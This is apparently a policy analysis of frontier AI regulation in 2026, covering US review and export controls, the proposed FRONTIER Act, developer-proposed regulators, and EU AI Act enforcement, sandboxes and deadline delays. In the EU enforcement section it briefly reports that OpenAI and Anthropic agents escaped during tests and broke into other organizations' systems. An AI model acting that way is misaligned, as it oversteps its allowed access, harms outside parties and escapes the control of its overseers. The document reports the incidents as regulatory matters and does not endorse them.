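The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now effectively runs a licensing system for frontier models. It says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and that companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

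The government can keep models off the market, as it did for 19 days in June. It formally targeted foreign access, but Americans lost access to the models too.

There is also good evidence, though from only one case, that a developer has waited for approval. OpenAI changed its launch plan at the government's request and launched broadly once the administration agreed. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies that released models in the fall waited for similar permission.

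The claim about standards and early access is harder to assess. The government sets the benchmark that decides which models the review covers, but we don't know whether it has a standard for release. OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part in early access, which is different from letting the government choose them. The think tank warns that an administration could give one political party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. That risk is a good reason to want public rules, but the think tank hasn't cited a case of this happening.

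The weakest claim is that the administration punishes companies for refusing to take part. Anthropic could not have refused to join the framework in June, because agencies did not finish it until August. The Center for American Progress points to a separate legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which makes retaliation plausible. But it also accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

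The administration says the review is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. The export controls did not strictly contradict the clause that disclaims licensing, because that clause covers only the section on voluntary review and the Commerce Department acted under other powers. The think tank nonetheless calls them a stark contradiction, and a developer that read the clause as a promise that it could release models freely would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

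Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that administration officials privately concede that leaving developers entirely alone is untenable, although the administration has publicly resisted anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

I think the argument is right that in the summer of 2026 the government could delay a frontier model, much as a licensing agency can, but I don't think that power amounted to a system. An ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and lets applicants appeal. Developers had none of these protections, which is arguably worse for them than licensing. Sacks had opposed the May draft because it might lead to licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned a week before the order that the lack of a settled process would invite improvised and excessive intervention, and the June controls confirmed their warning.

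### Rules that Congress could write

Three proposals from June and July would replace the current ad hoc process with written rules. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would separate routine checks from emergencies.

For the routine checks, the largest developers would hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report to the developer and the department at least every six months, and would also examine models that the developer uses only internally. A developer wouldn't need the verifier's approval to release a model, so a slow verifier couldn't delay a release.

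The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the developer's precautions. The bill would make this the legal standard for safety, and it is almost exactly the strict test of over-regulation. It is the right standard, but the bill leaves the verifiers and the regulator to estimate the benefits and the risk, which is the hard part.

The bill handles a verifier's mistakes better than Hadfield and Freedman's plan does. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had caught the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier would therefore lose money by missing a danger, as it would with a vigilant payment. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, so it would risk little beyond its business.

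In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk." That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An emergency would proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to respond first unless the danger is too urgent.
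2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it for 90 days at a time if new findings justify it.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds while no other order was in force, so the bill would permit a longer suspension without ordinary court review than the one Anthropic went through. Developers would gain a process in which the Secretary had to show them the evidence, describe any fix that would end the danger and notify Congress within three days.

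The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed the procedure. This rule might have prevented the June controls, but a future administration could argue that it was restricting foreign access for another reason. The bill would also override state audit laws for frontier developers. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

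Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the export controls, proposes mandatory tests modeled on aviation regulation. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw an unsafe model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. The agency or private organizations it authorizes would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The current order covers only hacking.

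The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) is more cautious than the comparison to aviation suggests. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and a description of each significantly more capable model when they release it. The framework sets no fixed period for review before release. It gives lawmakers several options for the power to block models. In one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. In another, it would have to persuade a court.

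These limits would protect developers from political favoritism but would also reduce safety somewhat. An agency that can't act on its own judgment depends on the evaluator to recognize the danger, and one that has to sue first may act too late. Anthropic would therefore allow temporary restrictions in urgent cases, but the restrictions would end unless a court upheld them.

On July 14, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have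 to pass them before being sold in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

Starting with a voluntary phase makes sense because a bad test does less damage when nobody has to pass it. It is hard to decide when a test works well enough to be required, since the companies that fund the body might prefer to keep it voluntary, or might welcome a requirement that keeps out new competitors. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

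The four designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | Who tests | Time limits | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nobody under the order, but agencies keep their other powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Reports at least every six months; emergency orders of 45 days, then 90 | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
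| Amodei and Anthropic | A government agency or authorized private evaluators | Risk reports at least every six months; no fixed review period | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails can't enter the US market |

### Queues and China

In August, Sacks objected that the kind of regulator Amodei wants would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Sacks argued that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't impose the same constraints on itself.

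Whether queues form depends largely on how many models the reviewers can test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Suppose those models arrived 15 days apart and each took 30 days to test. With a single team of testers, the sixth model would come out 105 days after its developer submitted it, and the backlog would keep growing. With two teams, every model would come out 30 days after submission. At 90 days per review, as in the May draft, the reviewers would need six teams to keep up.

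Without a backlog, the delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a developer can build its next model while officials test the current one. Each model arrives about a month late. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, so a month's delay would shrink the lead but not erase it. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that large companies may put off using a new model if they don't know whether it exposes them to attack, so review might win back some of the lost time.

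Amodei hasn't directly answered the point about queues. Amodei's August post defending Anthropic's proposals prompted Sacks's remark. In the post, Amodei argued that the effect of regulation depends on its content, but the exemptions it emphasized for smaller companies wouldn't keep large developers from having to wait. Amodei's June proposal to authorize private evaluators is a better answer, because they could hire more testers as demand grew. A firm deadline would also help. If a model could go on sale automatically after 30 days unless reviewers had found a specific danger, the government would bear the consequences of having too few testers. None of the proposals includes such a rule.

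Kahn replies that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. That shows China is willing to regulate AI, but labeling rules don't delay a release for a month. Hassabis's plan would at least make Chinese frontier models pass the same tests to be sold in the United States, though they could still reach customers first elsewhere.

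## Easier compliance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sets rules for frontier models and applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers don't need approval to release a model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them afterward. The Act includes two measures that make compliance easier. Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they obey the law. Companies can also try out new AI products in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test that takes place before the product has to meet every requirement.

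### What a signature is worth

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, summarize their training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk.

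The Act states these duties in a few lines. The code, which 13 independent experts drew up, spells them out in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The duties are the same for every developer, but signing changes how a developer proves that it meets them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains:

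| | Developer signs | Developer doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the code |
| **Scrutiny** | Mostly of whether it follows the code | Probably more requests for information and for access to its models |
| **Early gaps** | Treated as good faith while it puts the code into practice | No such allowance |

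Signers can also expect smaller fines if they break the law, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

A company that refuses to sign the EU code has the same duties as signers and more paperwork, whereas in the model of voluntary pledges it could escape every restriction by not signing. Signers can withdraw from the code at any time, but they would still have to obey the Act.

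The benefits of signing the code encourage developers to sign, but not to be careful. Suppose proving compliance costs a developer €5 million by its own method and €2 million through the code. Signing saves €3 million, but that won't persuade the developer to take a precaution that costs €40 million. Only the threat of a fine can do that. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, so the precaution is worth taking if skipping it carries more than a 1 in 15 chance of the maximum fine.

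### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. It called other parts of the code and the Act "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

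Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, haven't signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Dividing the code into chapters seems to have helped, since xAI might have rejected a single document over copyright. But the list of signers is weak evidence that the code made anyone safer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing probably required fewer changes from them than it would from a developer without one.

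### One duty, from the law to a company's files

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which risks to look for or how much risk is too much. The code names four risks that every signer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

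For cyberattacks, a signer has to do the following:

1. Write a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which ones the company will accept.
2. Test the model to find out which level it has reached.
3. Add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable by the framework's criteria.
4. Describe the tests, the safeguards and the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

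The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though a developer acting in good faith can submit an interim version and then the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release, so the paperwork needn't delay it.

OpenAI does much of this work under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model has "High" hacking capability if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Staff describe what the model can do in one report and the safeguards in another. An internal group reviews both and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

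The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so two signers could follow the same procedure and release models with very different levels of risk. California's SB 53, which also lets developers write their own frameworks, has the same weakness. The EU can partly correct this because the AI Office sees each company's reasoning and can order it to do more.

### The first four months of enforcement

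The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some leading developers how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that fails to answer gets a second request and then risks a fine (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs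 pratiques de sécurité*).

Signing the code doesn't protect a developer from scrutiny after a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it, but they came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, so it sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the office asked for more details, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, though officially it had only requested information (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

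The investigations could fail because of an exemption for research. The Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and it generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and face no fine under the Act even if the model attacked someone.

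The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, three advocacy groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

Under draft EU rules from October, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the AI Office's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would stop developers from escaping a fine by dragging out an investigation. But a fine that might come ten years later is a weak deterrent for a company trying to beat its competitors this year.

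### Testing without fines

Sandboxes are mainly for companies that build AI products, including "high-risk" ones such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. A company agrees on a test plan with a national authority, which supervises the test and advises on how to comply with the law. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. Small companies can normally take part for free.

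The authorities can't fine participants who keep to the plan and follow the official guidance in good faith, even if they break the Act. Suppose a company tests software that ranks job applicants, and the authority tells it to check the rankings for bias every month. The company does so, but is later found to have broken one of the Act's rules on training data. The authority can't fine the company for this, but could have if the company had skipped the checks.

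The sandbox removes a penalty that would go to the state, but participants remain liable for any harm they cause, so a rejected applicant could still sue. Some American proposals, by contrast, include safe harbors from injury suits.

Even so, companies may have reasons to stay out of the sandbox. They have to show an unfinished product to a regulator that may later investigate them. They must still meet the Act's requirements, and completing the sandbox doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. A company can get that presumption by following official technical standards instead, once they exist. Companies that do take part might choose the country with the most lenient sandbox.

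The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states, operating by August 2, 2026 (*Article 57*). Lawmakers have since moved the deadline to August 2027. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in April 2025. There doesn't seem to be an official count of the sandboxes now operating across the EU.

Many member states also seem to be behind on other preparations. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for AI market supervision, a step due in August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

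### What the British sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016 so that companies could test new financial products on real customers under supervision. In a 2017 report on lessons learned, the FCA said that about 90% of the firms that had completed tests in the first round were moving toward a wider launch. The figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these firms would have done so without the sandbox.

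Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that after firms entered the sandbox, they raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms, their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, and they were more likely to survive.

The main difficulty is that the FCA chose which firms to admit. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, looking for products that were innovative, good for consumers and ready to test. Suppose investors would back half of all strong firms and a quarter of weak ones, and the regulator admits the strong firms and rejects the weak ones. The admitted firms would then get funding twice as often as the rejected ones even if the sandbox had no effect.

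Cornelli and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing early entrants with firms that entered in later rounds. Since the FCA accepted both groups, they should be more alike than accepted and rejected firms. They also compared participants with similar firms that never entered. These comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that entry affected funding, but they can't rule out that firms applied just when their business was about to grow quickly.

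The result's implications for AI safety are less clear. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval, which helps a company raise money whether or not the test improved its product. The study measured benefits to firms, not harm to customers. The FCA could also relax some of its own rules for a test, whereas an EU sandbox mostly offers advice and protection from fines. The British evidence therefore supports using sandboxes to help young companies, but is little help in judging whether they prevent accidents.

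### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, and they concern high-risk products. The Commission considered an average high-risk system worth €170,000 and estimated what its supplier and user would pay. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, came to a much higher figure in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*

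| Estimate | Company | Duties counted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Supplier of one system | Data, documentation and other requirements | €6,000–7,000 |
| Commission | Supplier of one system | Checking that the system complies | €3,000–7,500 |
| Commission | User of one system | Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Center for Data Innovation | Business with €10 million in sales | All of the above kinds of duty, plus a new quality management system | Up to €400,000 |

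Most of the gap comes from the quality management system, the set of internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year of maintenance is about €401,000, so the think tank's figure is close to the worst case for a company with no existing system. Many makers of medical devices and machinery already have one.

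The Center for Data Innovation also put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that this applied worst-case costs far too widely, since only a small share of AI systems would be high-risk. Their objection is convincing for the total, but a start-up with one high-risk product and no quality system could still face a €400,000 bill, which could stop it from launching. The think tank's estimate is therefore the better guide for new suppliers, while the Commission's is better for established ones.

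Both estimates also predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they don't show what frontier developers pay. For those companies, paperwork probably costs little compared with computing. Delay would matter more, but the code requires little delay unless testing reveals a risk that the developer has to fix.

### Later deadlines

On July 8, 2026, the EU adopted a law to simplify the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its official name is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it has applied since late July. It moved several deadlines:

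| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| National sandboxes | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

The omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It didn't postpone the safety duties of frontier developers, so most of the relief went to companies that make or use high-risk products.

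The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that has to keep its error rate "appropriate" without a standard must guess what the regulator will accept. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Without them, careful companies might pay for precautions that don't improve safety.

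A cover note to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) forecasts that companies will save €5 billion by 2029. This figure seems to cover a wider package that includes changes to the reporting of cyber incidents, so it isn't an estimate of the savings from the AI delay alone.

One objection is that postponement rewards companies that didn't prepare. Suppose preparing on time costs a company €200,000. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to hurry and pays €300,000. If the deadline is postponed, it can follow the finished standards and pays only €150,000. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is more than two in three. Before the omnibus, few companies would have had reason to be that confident. Now that the EU has postponed a deadline, they may expect it to do so again and prepare late for the next deadline.

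Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, opposed delaying the Act in September 2025, having earlier warned that a delay could undermine legal certainty (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

The delay also means that job applicants and borrowers will go another 16 months without the Act's protection from badly designed high-risk systems, although older laws on discrimination and privacy still apply.

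The case for relief is strong only where companies needed a missing standard to comply. Keeping records of how a system works, for example, doesn't require much guesswork even without a standard. A narrower law could have postponed only the duties that depended on unfinished standards. It would have been harder to write, but companies that had prepared for the other duties would have kept more of their advantage.

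### Duties that wait for cheaper tools

The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a latest start date in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for, but the rules will take effect even if the standards are late again.

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose a different kind of condition, an "automatability trigger", in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect AI systems to take over much compliance work, such as collecting records, running tests and drafting reports. A legislature could therefore pass a new AI duty now but delay its start until AI tools can do most of the work cheaply.

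In their sample clause, a law would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found a suitable automated system for deciding which models the law covers. The system would have to be available to every company on fair terms, with a suggested maximum error rate of 1% and a suggested maximum price of $10,000 per model.

Progress in AI would itself make regulation cheaper to comply with. Small companies would benefit most, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over billions in sales. A trigger would also avoid one problem with the omnibus, because companies couldn't gain a postponement by being unprepared.

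The case for delaying a duty depends on how much harm the duty prevents. Suppose compliance costs an industry €5 million this year, and better tools halve the cost every year. If the duty prevents €2 million in harm a year, it becomes worthwhile only in the third year, when compliance costs €1.25 million. Starting immediately would cause a net loss of €3.5 million over the first two years. But if the duty prevents €20 million in harm a year, waiting until the third year would forgo €32.5 million in net benefits. A trigger based only on the cost of compliance would delay the duty equally in both cases.

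Triggers therefore suit routine duties better than precautions against catastrophe. A model might be able to help with a biological attack before any tool can check cheaply whether its developer has taken enough care. Lawmakers could guard against this by setting a deadline for the duty to begin, as in the Commission's first proposal, or by letting it begin early if models become dangerously capable.

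Someone also has to decide when the tools are good enough. The companies best able to build them may be the frontier developers subject to the duty, and they might be slow to release tools that bring new rules into force. If they do build the tools, a regulator would have to check that a developer's own AI isn't overlooking the developer's mistakes.

Automation also helps more with paperwork than with safety itself. An AI system can draft a risk report in minutes, but fixing the flaw described in it may still take months. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation will remain costly even after much of the work is automated. Easier reporting could also overwhelm a regulator with 36 evaluators unless the regulator gets better tools too.

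The EU is taking a small step in this direction. From December 2027, some organizations that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on people's rights before they deploy it. Uuk reports that the Commission is testing a template for these assessments and plans to turn it into an automated tool. The requirement will take effect whether or not the tool works well.
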